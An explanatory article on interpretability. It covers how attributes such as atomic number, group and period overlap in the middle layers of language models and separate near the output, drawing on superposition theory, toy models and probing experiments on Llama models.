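# Overlap of attributes in the middle layers of language models and their separation near the output

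## Hidden states, attributes and the hypothesis

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns each word into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer before making its prediction. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers encode, and at which layer. This is difficult for a single fact and harder for things that have many properties at once.

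Magnesium has atomic number 12 and sits in group 2 (the second column) and period 3 (the third row) of the periodic table. When a prompt asks a model for the atomic number alone, the numbers inside the network also carry information about the group and the period. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, proposed that related properties share overlapping representations in the middle layers and that these representations separate in the last layers. They worked with Meta's Llama models and the first 50 chemical elements. Their hypothesis is hard to state precisely because "separate" can mean several things.

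### From tokens to a prediction

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table called the embedding matrix. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at its own position. Neither part overwrites the vector. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, each adds its output to what is already there:

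hidden state after layer l = hidden state after layer l − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is called the hidden state, or residual stream. In Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models in Lei and Cooper's study, it has about eight thousand numbers and passes through 80 layers. Smaller models have fewer layers, so researchers often compare models by relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 40 of 80 and layer 16 of 32 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

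After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. After "The atomic number of magnesium is", the token "12" should have the highest probability. Researchers can also apply the unembedding matrix to the hidden state from an earlier layer. This technique, called the logit lens, shows what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

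Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, whatever layer 20 adds stays in the sum unless later layers cancel it or outweigh it with larger additions. So if attributes move apart or fade on the way to the output, at least one later layer must cause the change.

### Why the position of a token matters

Every token has its own hidden state, and attention lets that state draw only on the token itself and earlier ones. In the prompt "Magnesium's atomic number is", "magnesium" comes before "atomic number", so the hidden state at "magnesium" cannot depend on which property the prompt asks for. It can hold only what the model associates with magnesium in general. The hidden state at "is", the last token, draws on the whole prompt, and the unembedding turns it into an answer. Lei and Cooper took most of their measurements at this last token.

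*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) compared hidden states at the entity's own token and at the last token, using pairs of prompts that ask the same thing about different entities, such as the capital of France and the capital of Japan. The experiment copied the state at one position from one prompt's run into the other's and checked whether the answer switched from Paris to Tokyo. In early and middle layers, copying the state at the entity's token switched the answer in 90–100% of cases, while copying the state at the last token did so in about 2.4%. In late layers the pattern reversed, with 2–4% at the entity's token and 88–97% at the last token. The models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters) and the prompts were simple fill-in-the-blank sentences, but the pattern held in all four models.

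The low early figure shows that the information at the last token does not yet determine the answer. The hidden state there may still contain information about the entity, because later layers can undo the swap by retrieving the original entity from its own token. By Agarwal's measure, the information at the last token began to determine the answer at between 0.63 and 0.89 of the depth, depending on the model. A researcher who reads magnesium's group from the last token at half depth may therefore be reading information that has little effect on the output so far.

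### Attributes and linear probes

Magnesium is an entity; its atomic number, group and period are attributes. To check whether hidden states contain an attribute, researchers train a linear probe. They collect the hidden states **h** at one layer for many elements and fit a weight vector **w** and a constant b, so that the estimate

ŷ = **w** · **h** + b

comes as close as possible to the true value: 12 for magnesium's atomic number, 20 for calcium's. They then test the probe on hidden states it has not seen. For attributes with categories, such as metal and non-metal, a similar formula gives each category a score and the highest score wins. Repeating the procedure at every layer yields a curve that shows where in the network the attribute is easy to read.

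Ferrando and colleagues caution that an accurate probe establishes a correlation between hidden states and labels but does not establish that the model uses the information. The probe direction, which is the weight vector **w**, can also differ from the attribute direction, which is the direction in which the hidden state moves when the attribute's value changes. They can differ because a good probe tilts away from directions along which hidden states vary for unrelated reasons, even if the attribute varies along them too.

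Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that detected the concept best differed from the one that changed the model's output most. The angle between two attributes may therefore depend on which kind of direction the researcher compares.

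### The hypothesis in its two versions

In their February 2025 preprint, Lei and Cooper wrote that intermediate layers "encode factual knowledge by superimposing related attributes in overlapping spaces", and that later layers "progressively separate attribute representations". They first guessed this from plots of the hidden states, then supported it with probes. The probe directions for different attributes were more alike in the middle layers than in the late ones.

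In the October 2025 version, *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?*, Lei and Cooper (2025) wrote instead that middle layers encode continuous, overlapping attributes and that deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between categories. They moved the comparison of probe directions to an appendix and shifted their emphasis for the late layers from separating different attributes to distinguishing more clearly between the values of one attribute.

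### Two uses of the word "superposition"

The preprint describes the change across depth as a transition from superposition to separation. In interpretability research, "superposition" normally has a narrower meaning. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for networks that represent more features, or properties of the input, than they have dimensions. A space with d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up traces of others. The features remain useful only if some decoder can recover them despite this interference, a condition that *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) includes in a formal definition.

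Lei and Cooper give roughly this standard meaning in their review of earlier work, but their result concerns something else. Atomic number, group and period are three attributes in a space of about eight thousand dimensions, which has ample room for three directions at right angles. If their directions overlap anyway, the likelier reason is that the attributes are related. Atomic number rises with period, so a direction that tracks one will partly track the other. The layer also holds much more than the periodic table and may well be short of dimensions overall, but that shortage alone would not explain why related attributes in particular should overlap.

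Two random directions in eight thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. A layer can therefore hold more features than it has dimensions while most pairs of them stay almost orthogonal. This means that the amount of overlap between two attributes doesn't prove whether the layer has room for more features. "Overlap" is the safer word for what Lei and Cooper describe, because it means only that two attributes share directions or subspaces, for whatever reason.

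### Four readings of "separation"

"Separation" is a more ambiguous term in the hypothesis than "overlap". It has at least four meanings, and Lei and Cooper's evidence mainly concerns three of them: angular separation, class separation and selection.

*Angular separation* means that the directions of two attributes become closer to orthogonal. For magnesium, one direction is how the hidden state would move if the atomic number went from 12 to 13, and the other is how it would move if the period went from 3 to 4. With angular separation, these two directions would end up at a right angle. The evidence would be many pairs of attributes whose directions have a cosine well away from zero in the middle layers and near zero in the last ones.

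*Causal separation* means that an intervention can change one attribute without changing the others. For example, a researcher could alter the hidden state so that the model places magnesium in group 13 but still gives its atomic number as 12. To support this reading, researchers would have to make such edits at many layers, ask the model about the other attributes after each edit, and find that the side effects shrink with depth.

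*Class separation* involves only one attribute, whose values become easier to tell apart. Magnesium's hidden state would be more clearly grouped with those of the other group 2 elements and further from those of group 1. A sign of class separation is that a classifier predicts the exact group more accurately from late layers than from middle ones, as Lei and Cooper report in the October version.

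*Selection* means that the hidden state keeps or amplifies the requested attribute while the others fade. When the prompt asks for magnesium's atomic number, the 12 stays readable at the last token, and the group and period become harder to recover. A researcher can test this by probing for the group on prompts that ask for something else. The probe's accuracy should fall in the late layers on those prompts but not on prompts that ask for the group.

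It would be convenient if the four went together, but they need not. Take two probe directions, **w₁** for atomic number and **w₂** for group, that overlap without being parallel. Moving the hidden state along

**δ** = **w₁** − [(**w₁** · **w₂**) / (**w₂** · **w₂**)] **w₂**

changes the reading for atomic number and leaves the reading for group exactly where it was, because **w₂** · **δ** = 0. Overlapping directions are thus compatible with separate control, at least as far as the two probes can register it. Orthogonal directions, for their part, do not guarantee separate control. If later layers work out the group from the atomic number, an edit to the atomic number will change both answers, whatever the angle.

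Class separation is even weaker evidence for the original claim, because the groups can become easier to tell apart while the angle between group and period stays the same. If selection were complete, the hidden state would no longer encode the group, so the angle between group and atomic number would have no clear meaning.

### Why the choice of layer matters

Several practical techniques, including monitoring, require choosing a layer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a layer from the middle of the model and add little computation, because the model computes its hidden states anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, chosen by cross-validation.

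If related properties overlap most in the middle layers, a probe for attacks there might also respond to requests that merely resemble them. Kramár and colleagues note that legitimate questions about defensive security are very similar to harmful ones. Whether a later layer would help depends on what "separation" means. If it means that the angles between the properties' directions grow, a later layer could give a cleaner signal. If it means that the model keeps only the properties it needs for the next token, a later layer could be worse, because the property may have faded by then. For simple detection, the choice of layer may not matter much. In Sadeghi and Becker's three models, probes at about 0.44 of the depth scored on average within 0.004 of the best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

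Steering, which adds a direction to the hidden state to change the output, is more sensitive to depth. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a layer where an attribute is easy to read can be a poor place to change it. The paper studied emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. The best layer for probing lay anywhere from 0.29 to 1.00 of the depth, while the best layer for steering stayed between 0.48 and 0.74. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering towards joy at layer 18 had about seven times the effect of steering at layer 27, the last layer, where the probe worked best. That comparison rests on 30 prompts, and the uncertainty around the layer 18 result just includes zero. The paper's headline figure of 26 compares steering at four layers together with steering at one.

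The problem is most acute in knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question and its old answers to all others. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that editing one well-chosen layer for every fact often works nearly as well as picking the best layer for each. Choosing the layer by causal tracing, a standard method for locating the layers that contribute to recalling a fact, worked less well. On a benchmark of biographical facts, edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded at a rate of 0.83 at the best fixed layer, against 0.69 when causal tracing guided the choice. These rates measure how often the model gave the new answer. An edit that changes the model's answer about magnesium's group should also leave its answer for the atomic number at 12. Whether it does depends on causal separation, which neither a probe's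 accuracy nor the angle between two probes measures directly.

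## Superposition in theory and in small trained models

How easily a researcher can read or change one attribute without disturbing another depends partly on how crowded the layer is. The theory of superposition describes crowding in a simplified layer, where the researcher knows every feature and its direction.

### More features than dimensions

Suppose a layer has m dimensions and stores n features, with n larger than m. Each feature i has a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a direction **wᵢ**. The hidden state is the sum

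**h** = f₁**w₁** + f₂**w₂** + … + fₙ**wₙ**

or **h** = W**f** for short, where the columns of the matrix W are the directions. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of **h** with **wᵢ**. If all directions have length 1, the result is

**wᵢ** · **h** = fᵢ + the sum of (**wᵢ** · **wⱼ**) fⱼ over all other features j

The sum on the right is interference from other features that are present. The matrix WᵀW contains all the dot products **wᵢ** · **wⱼ**, so it shows which features interfere with each other. Without interference, it would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which is impossible when n exceeds m.

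The unavoidable interference can still be small. The Welch bound, a result from 1974 that Shi and colleagues review, states that among n unit vectors in m dimensions, at least one pair has a cosine whose absolute value is no less than

√[(n − m) / (m(n − 1))]

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, the value for directions 120° apart. When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m, so it shrinks as the layer gets wider.

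In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Lucas Prieto and colleagues at Imperial College London turn overlap and recovery into a formal definition. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- Every feature in the set has a direction that is not orthogonal to that of at least one other feature in the set.
- A single decoder recovers each feature with R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance that the researcher chooses.

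R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. It equals 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always guessing the average.

The set can be small, such as atomic number, group and period in a layer with eight thousand dimensions, but the layer as a whole must hold more features than dimensions. The definition applies to directions rather than neurons, which are the individual coordinates of the vector. If two features have orthogonal directions at 45° to the coordinate axes, a neuron can respond to both even though they do not interfere with each other.

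### Linear and non-linear recovery

Whether a decoder can recover a feature may depend on which operations it can use. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The features point in opposite directions in a single dimension, so the hidden state is the number h = f₁ − f₂. One possible decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where the ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

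| f₁ | f₂ | h | estimate of f₁ | estimate of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

The decoder fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². Dividing this error by the variance, p(1 − p), and subtracting the result from 1 gives R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). If each feature is present 1% of the time, R² is about 0.99.

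A linear decoder can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant. Its best estimate of f₁ is h/2 + p, which has an R² of exactly 0.5 however rare the features are. When only the second feature is present, the estimate of the first is about −0.5 instead of 0. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when a linear decoder reaches the tolerance, and non-linear when only a non-linear one does.

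A linear probe might read magnesium's group poorly at one layer and well at the next, even though the earlier layer already contained all the information about the group. The later layer may only have converted that information into a form the probe can read.

Linear decoders do much better in a wide layer than in one dimension, as long as few features are present at once. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proved that for randomly oriented directions, a width proportional to the number of features present times the logarithm of the number stored is enough for accurate linear decoding. For example, by Vompa's formula, a layer with 8,192 dimensions and a million stored features with values between −1 and 1 could have about 50 features present at once, and the simple dot-product readout would get every value right to within 0.5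 with 99% probability.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies a ReLU decoder that only has to identify which features are present. When feature directions are well spread, the decoder succeeds on almost all combinations of up to roughly m/log n features, but it succeeds on every combination only up to roughly √m features, ignoring constant factors. With m at 8,192, √m is about 90, so three attributes of one element are few by comparison. However, these results assume that directions are random or well spread, and the directions of related attributes may be neither.

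### What small networks learn

A proof that a layer could store many features does not establish that training will produce such a layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this on very small networks and artificial data. Most of them worked at the AI company Anthropic, and their experiments became the standard reference on the subject. Each input is a list of n feature values. A value is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions and reconstructs it as

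ReLU(WᵀW**f** + **b**)

where **b** contains a learned constant for each feature. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, with more weight on features that the researchers designated as important.

In one series, the networks had 20 features and 5 dimensions. When every feature was present in every input, the network stored the five most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the other fifteen. As sparsity rose, it stored more features by letting their directions overlap, beginning with the less important ones. At first the overlapping features formed opposite pairs, like the two features in one dimension above. At higher sparsity, features formed other arrangements. For example, five equally important features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon, and a larger network with 400 features in 30 dimensions also produced triangles and tetrahedra.

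Sparsity matters because overlap causes most of its error when several features are present together. If only one is present, it adds a negative amount to the readout of any feature in an opposing direction, and the ReLU removes that amount. A slightly negative constant in **b** lets the ReLU remove small positive amounts too. As features become rarer, a larger share of inputs contain at most one of them, so the network gains more from storing an extra feature than it loses to interference. A network without the ReLU cannot remove interference, and in the same experiment it kept only the five most important features at every level of sparsity.

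Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how much of this applies to real networks, and suspected that the neat shapes came partly from their set-up. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with large numbers of features and dimensions. As the layer gets wider, the model goes from storing only some of the features to storing all of them.

### When features are related

The features in those experiments were independent, but an element's attributes are not. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks in which some features were always present together. With enough dimensions, the networks represented these features in orthogonal directions. With fewer dimensions, they placed the directions close together. With fewer still, they merged two features a and b into the single direction (a + b)/√2 and lost the difference between them. In these networks, relatedness affected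 which features overlapped only when there were too few dimensions to keep them all orthogonal.

Prieto and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each passage. They then trained a network of the same design to compress and reconstruct these records. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. With 800, the clusters were weaker until the researchers added weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights.

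The clusters form because interference between related features can be helpful. "Christmas" is more likely to appear in a passage that contains "December", so a readout of "Christmas" is often more accurate if it picks up some of "December". The effect was strong for words about the Beatles. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames very poorly when each was the only word in the input. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of that word. When similar surrounding words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative constant kept the network from including "Beatles" in its output.

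Overlap of this sort need not prevent linear decoding. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, and none was orthogonal to the others, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. This is possible because features that vary together take up fewer dimensions than there are features. Weight decay favours such arrangements because they need smaller weights. The squared weights add up to about m if the network uses the shared structure, and to about n if every feature has its own direction of length 1.

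### Would related attributes overlap if there were room?

In these small networks, correlated features stop overlapping when there are enough dimensions. Prieto and colleagues gave one network twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the features' directions formed a circle. Between six and ten, they formed opposite pairs. At twelve, enough for each feature to have its own dimension, they became orthogonal. The clusters that returned with weight decay are consistent with this, because the network that formed them still had to fit 10,000 words into 800 dimensions.

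A language model may be different, because a layer that stores far more than the periodic table may not have enough room overall. If so, these experiments suggest that attributes that often occur together are likely candidates for overlap.

Attributes can also appear to overlap in a network of any width. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to state the relative position of two American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. The network's vectors for the cities came to contain a map. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities they had not been trained on with an R² of 0.98, although all pairs of cities occurred together equally often. The map formed because computing the answers required the coordinates, not because the network lacked dimensions.

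Something similar could happen with atomic number and period, which have a correlation of 0.94 across the first 50 elements. If a model represented both along a single line, one could describe this as two overlapping attributes or as one quantity from which both can be read. The angle between the probes would not show which description is better.

### Depth and the output vocabulary

Each of these small networks compresses its input once and reconstructs it once, so the results do not directly predict what happens in middle and late layers. A transformer's hidden state has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so crowding can ease towards the output only if the model stores fewer features there or fewer of them are present at once. The theory does not establish whether either happens, so counts of features in real models are relevant.

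The size of the vocabulary, however, limits how far features can separate at the last layer. The unembedding matrix contains one vector for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state. Llama-3.1-70B has about 128,000 tokens and 8,192 dimensions, so these vectors cannot all be orthogonal. Vocabularies are typically much larger than hidden states. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens for vocabularies, compared with only a few thousand dimensions for hidden states. If tokens count as features, superposition cannot end at the last layer, regardless of what happens in earlier layers.

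This forces only a slight overlap. For Llama's numbers, the Welch bound is 0.011, about the typical size of the cosine between two random directions. Suppose that all output directions had length 1 and were evenly spread, and that the last hidden state had length 20 and pointed in the output direction of the token "12". That token would score 20, and most others would score within a few tenths of zero. The softmax function exponentiates these scores, so "12" would receive a probability above 99.9% even with 128,000 other tokens. The softmax makes small interference harmless here, much as the ReLU does in the toy models.

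The limit also does not prevent individual attributes from separating, because it applies to the whole set of output directions rather than to any particular pair. Up to 8,192 directions could be exactly orthogonal while the rest lay between them. Atomic number, group and period could therefore have orthogonal directions in the last layer or any other, so the size of the vocabulary is not evidence for or against angular separation.

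The answers to the questions about magnesium, "12", "2" and "3", are themselves tokens. If the prompt asks for the atomic number and the last hidden state also points strongly towards "2", the model gives too much probability to a wrong answer, which training penalizes. The model should therefore learn to select the requested answer by keeping the others out of the directions that the unembedding reads. The other answers might remain in directions that barely affect the scores, where a probe could find them.

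Some evidence suggests that overlap at the output measurably increases a model's loss, the measure of its prediction error. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) treats each token's output vector as a feature and derives how the overlaps contribute to the loss. If the vectors spread out evenly, this contribution depends on the squared cosines between them, which average 1/m for vectors of width m, so doubling the width should halve it. Shi and colleagues report that the corresponding fit to open-weight language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted 1. *Emergent phases of superposition* derives a similar inverse relation for the toy model once it is wide enough to store every feature.

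The match is suggestive, but Shi and colleagues point out that measurements of the output matrix do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Overlap can also help a network learn. In a small network with 1,024 features, Chen and colleagues found that squeezing the features into half as many dimensions sped up the middle of training, because the network learned rare features alongside frequent ones. The number of dimensions still limited the network's final accuracy.

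### Holding several candidates at once

In small transformers trained to search graphs, researchers can follow a hidden state as it changes from representing several possible answers to representing one. In this work, "superposition" means that a single hidden state is a mixture of several candidates. The network receives a list of arrows between nodes, a starting node and two possible destinations, and must decide which destination can be reached from the starting node by following the arrows.

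A language model normally reasons in text, so at each step it has to write down one node. With a method called continuous thought, it instead feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, without turning it into a token. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can solve the problem this way. In their construction, the thought after c steps is

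(the sum of the vectors of all nodes reachable within c steps) / √(the number of those nodes)

The first layer links each arrow to the nodes at its two ends. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every arrow that starts from a node it contains and adds the nodes those arrows point to. The feed-forward block then removes weak traces of other nodes and evens out the weights of the remaining ones. If arrows run from A to B, A to C and C to D, the thought contains A at the start, then A, B and C, then all four.

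Trained networks learned something close to this. A two-layer network with 768 dimensions solved nearly all problems that needed three or four steps. When reasoning in text, the same network solved about 75%, and a twelve-layer network solved 83%. Guessing would give 50%. The thoughts had larger dot products with reachable nodes than with unreachable ones. The mixture was uneven, with more weight on the nodes the search had just reached and most on those along the correct path.

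The second layer, which produces this mixture, is also the last. During the search, then, the network holds several candidates at exactly the depth where the hypothesis about Llama would lead one to expect separation. It commits to an answer only when it reaches a special token that asks for one. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, analysed this step in a simplified model. At the answer token, the first layer copies in the final thought with all its nodes. The second layer then raises the scores of both destinations, so that the score of a node is

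a × (its weight in the thought) + b × (1 if it is one of the two destinations, otherwise 0)

Only the reachable destination receives both terms, so the model selects it when a and b have suitable values, as they do after training. At this one token, the model has a mixture after the first layer and a single answer after the second.

This is selection rather than angular separation. Both mathematical analyses assume that the nodes have exactly orthogonal vectors, so the vectors do not interfere and the angles between them do not change. The mixture therefore does not meet Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition. Also, only one of the candidates can be the correct answer, whereas magnesium's atomic number, group and period are all true together.

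The networks learn to keep several nodes even though each training example shows only one path. Zhu and colleagues traced this to how strongly a thought attends to the relevant arrows. Very strong attention would favour the node with the most arrows leading to it, which is often not the next node on the example's path. The strength therefore levels off during training, which leaves several nodes with comparable weights. In their experiment, it levelled off after about 125 passes through the data, and the finished network answered 96.2% of test problems correctly.

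Models first trained to predict ordinary text behave differently. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) gave the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B blends of several token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. Replacing a blend with its most probable token hardly changed the hidden states; the average cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.996. But the blends were already nearly pure, which weakens this evidence against mixtures. Their average entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, was 0.18 nats, roughly that of a 95–5 split between two tokens.

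Their test of fine-tuned models is more convincing. They trained GPT-2 and three other small pretrained models to use continuous thoughts on graph problems, then removed the thoughts. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, so the models had learned a shortcut from the question to the answer. In a two-layer network trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task, removing the thoughts cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

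Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also used the logit lens to track predictions through the layers. The entropy of the predicted tokens fell sharply in the last layers of the pretrained and fine-tuned models, but much less in networks trained from scratch. They attribute the drop to pretraining, which teaches a model to concentrate probability on one next token. This fits selection near the output, but the high entropy in the middle layers could reflect either several candidates or just a hidden state that the unembedding cannot yet decode.

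## Probing experiments on the periodic table

Lei and Cooper looked for overlap and separation in language models trained on ordinary text. They used the periodic table because its facts are common in such text, easy to check and closely related to one another. They took five measurements at different depths and made one intervention. Most of the results fit selection or class separation better than a change in the angles between attributes.

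### Prompts, models and probes

Lei and Cooper limited the study to the first 50 elements, from hydrogen to tin, because Llama 7B sometimes misremembered facts about heavier elements and they wanted to study how models represent what they know. For each attribute, they wrote 11 prompt templates in each of two styles. Continuation prompts stop just before the answer, as in "The atomic number of Al is". Question prompts, such as "What is the atomic number of Al?", usually lead the model to begin its answer with a word like "The". With 50 elements and 11 templates, each style gives 550 prompts per attribute.

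They ran the prompts through Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B and recorded the hidden state at the last token after every layer. They trained a separate linear probe for each attribute at each layer. For numerical attributes (atomic number, atomic mass, electronegativity, period and group), they used support vector regression, which fits a linear formula while ignoring errors below a set size. For categorical attributes, they used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes. Group and period can be treated as numbers or as labels, so both kinds of probe apply to them.

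The scores come from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, trains a probe on four of them and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once.

Lei and Cooper got the idea of overlap from t-SNE plots of the 70B model's 550 hidden states for atomic number. t-SNE draws high-dimensional points on a page so that near neighbours stay close. At layer 1, the points clustered by template. At layer 50, they formed a tight cluster for each element, and chemically similar elements lay near one another even though the prompts concerned only atomic number. At layer 80, the clusters were looser and less coherently arranged by group and category. A t-SNE plot's appearance depends on its settings, so they used the plots only to suggest hypotheses.

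### Cosines between probes and maps between attributes

The measurement closest to the original hypothesis is the cosine between the weight vectors of the probes for two attributes, which Lei and Cooper calculated at each of the 80 layers of the 70B model. For comparison, they estimated that 99.9% of random pairs of vectors in a space with the same number of dimensions have a cosine between −0.036 and 0.036.

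The cosines between probes were high in the first layers, where the hidden states mostly reflect the wording of the prompt. They fell as the model began to process the meaning, rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the end. This is the study's only direct evidence on angular separation, and it is valid only if the angle between two probes reflects the angle between the attributes.

The second measurement asks how well one attribute's hidden states predict another's. Let **a** be the hidden state after "the atomic number of magnesium is", and **g** the hidden state after "the group of magnesium is". Lei and Cooper reduced both to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. They then fitted a matrix M and a constant vector **c** so that

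**g** ≈ M**a** + **c**

held as closely as possible across the training elements, and tested the fit on the remaining ones. With one template and 50 elements, each fit had only about 40 examples to learn from.

In the 70B model, R² followed the same pattern as the cosines. It started high, dipped, peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the end. The preprint treats both curves as evidence that attributes overlap and then separate. But a linear map can rotate a space, so M could turn **a** into **g**, or the reverse, perfectly even if they lay in orthogonal subspaces. The middle-layer peak in R² is therefore evidence of shared information about the element rather than shared directions.

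Selection would explain the late decline without any change in angles. If the hidden state after the group prompt ends up containing only the answer, "2", it is the same for beryllium, magnesium, calcium and strontium, and no map can recover their atomic numbers from it. Recovering the group from the atomic number is difficult for a different reason. The atomic number determines the group, but not linearly. From argon to potassium, the atomic number rises from 18 to 19 while the group drops from 18 to 1, and a linear map could not reproduce that drop from a state that held only the atomic number along a line.

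### Attributes that the prompt does not ask for

A more direct test of selection is to ask the model about one attribute and probe for another. Lei and Cooper trained probes for the same target attribute, such as the group, on hidden states from three sources:

- *Matching*: the last token of prompts that ask for the group.
- *Non-matching*: the last token of prompts that ask for a different attribute.
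- *No mention*: the element's own token, before the prompt has named any attribute.

Each source had its own probe, so a low score means that even a probe trained on those states could not predict the group well. A change in the direction that encodes the group cannot explain the low score, because that would only affect a probe trained on other states.

The non-matching prompts use six pairs of attributes with no direct linear relationship. Otherwise, a probe might seem to find the atomic mass in a prompt about the atomic number just because the two rise together.

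Halfway through the network, the probes read an attribute better from the last token of non-matching prompts than from the element's own token. Lei and Cooper suggest that related attributes are entangled there, so a question about one also brings up the others. A simpler possible explanation is that the last token comes after the prompt has named a chemical property, which makes it clear that the subject is chemistry, while the element's own token may come before any such clue.

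From a relative depth of about 0.6 onwards, the matching prompts gave the best scores and the non-matching prompts the worst, and the gap between these two kept growing. To test the trend, Lei and Cooper used the Mann–Kendall statistic, which compares every pair of layers:

τ = (pairs where the gap is larger at the deeper layer − pairs where it is smaller) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the gap grew at every step, and a τ near 0 means it had no trend. Across 15 tests, covering five attributes in each of three models, the median τ was 0.77, and the increase was statistically significant in 14 after correction for multiple testing. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.77 means the deeper layer had the larger gap in about 88% of pairs of layers.

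The statistical significance is probably overstated because the standard test assumes independent observations. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and so give similar scores, and the 15 tests share the same 50 elements and one family of models. Even so, a trend this consistent is good evidence for selection, and it is the study's strongest result on how attributes separate.

Selection was incomplete, however, since the probes could detect the attributes in all three sources, including the non-matching prompts. A growing gap also does not show how much of the change comes from the unrequested attribute fading and how much from the requested one becoming clearer. Neither effect would imply a change in the angle between the two attributes.

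### Numbers in the middle, categories at the end

The fourth measurement compares regression with classification on continuation prompts that ask for the attribute being probed. Regression worked well in the middle layers, sometimes better than at the end of the model. Classification accuracy in the middle layers was only about 0.6 for group and 0.7 for period, but it rose to about 1.0 for both at the end.

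These middle-layer accuracies are still far above chance. The largest group among the first 50 elements has five members and the largest period has 18, so a classifier that always chose the most common label would score 0.10 for group and 0.36 for period. Most of the errors at layer 40 of the 70B model placed elements in a neighbouring group or period. For the coarser distinction between metals and non-metals, accuracy in the middle layers was at least as high as in the last layers.

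Lei and Cooper conclude that the middle layers encode numerical attributes as continuous quantities and that later layers sharpen the boundaries between values. This sharpening is class separation, so it does not show how the attributes group and period are related.

Part of the contrast may come from the probes. If a layer stored the period along a line, with 1 at one end and 5 at the other, regression would do very well. A classifier that learned to recognize each period separately would do poorly on period 3, because no single cut through the line separates 3 from all the other periods. Low classification accuracy in the middle layers is therefore compatible with a hidden state that contains the period quite precisely.

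At the end of the network, by contrast, a probe is almost guaranteed high accuracy if the model answers correctly. The last hidden state must give the token "2" a high score after both "the group of magnesium is" and the same prompt about calcium, so the two states will resemble each other in the directions that the unembedding uses. This similarity would help with the ten groups that have only two members among the first 50 elements. For example, a probe trained on the last hidden state for zinc should easily classify cadmium as group 12.

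Results from Llama 2 7B provide some support for this explanation. Accuracy for group was below 0.4 in Llama 2 7B and above 0.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, although regression worked about equally well in both. Lei and Cooper suspect that the tokenizer causes the difference. Llama 3.1 has a single token for each number below 1000, while Llama 2 splits "12" into "1" and "2". In Llama 2, the answers for group 1 and for groups 10 to 18 therefore all start with the same digit. If the late layers sharpen whatever distinguishes the next token, they would not necessarily keep these ten groups apart.

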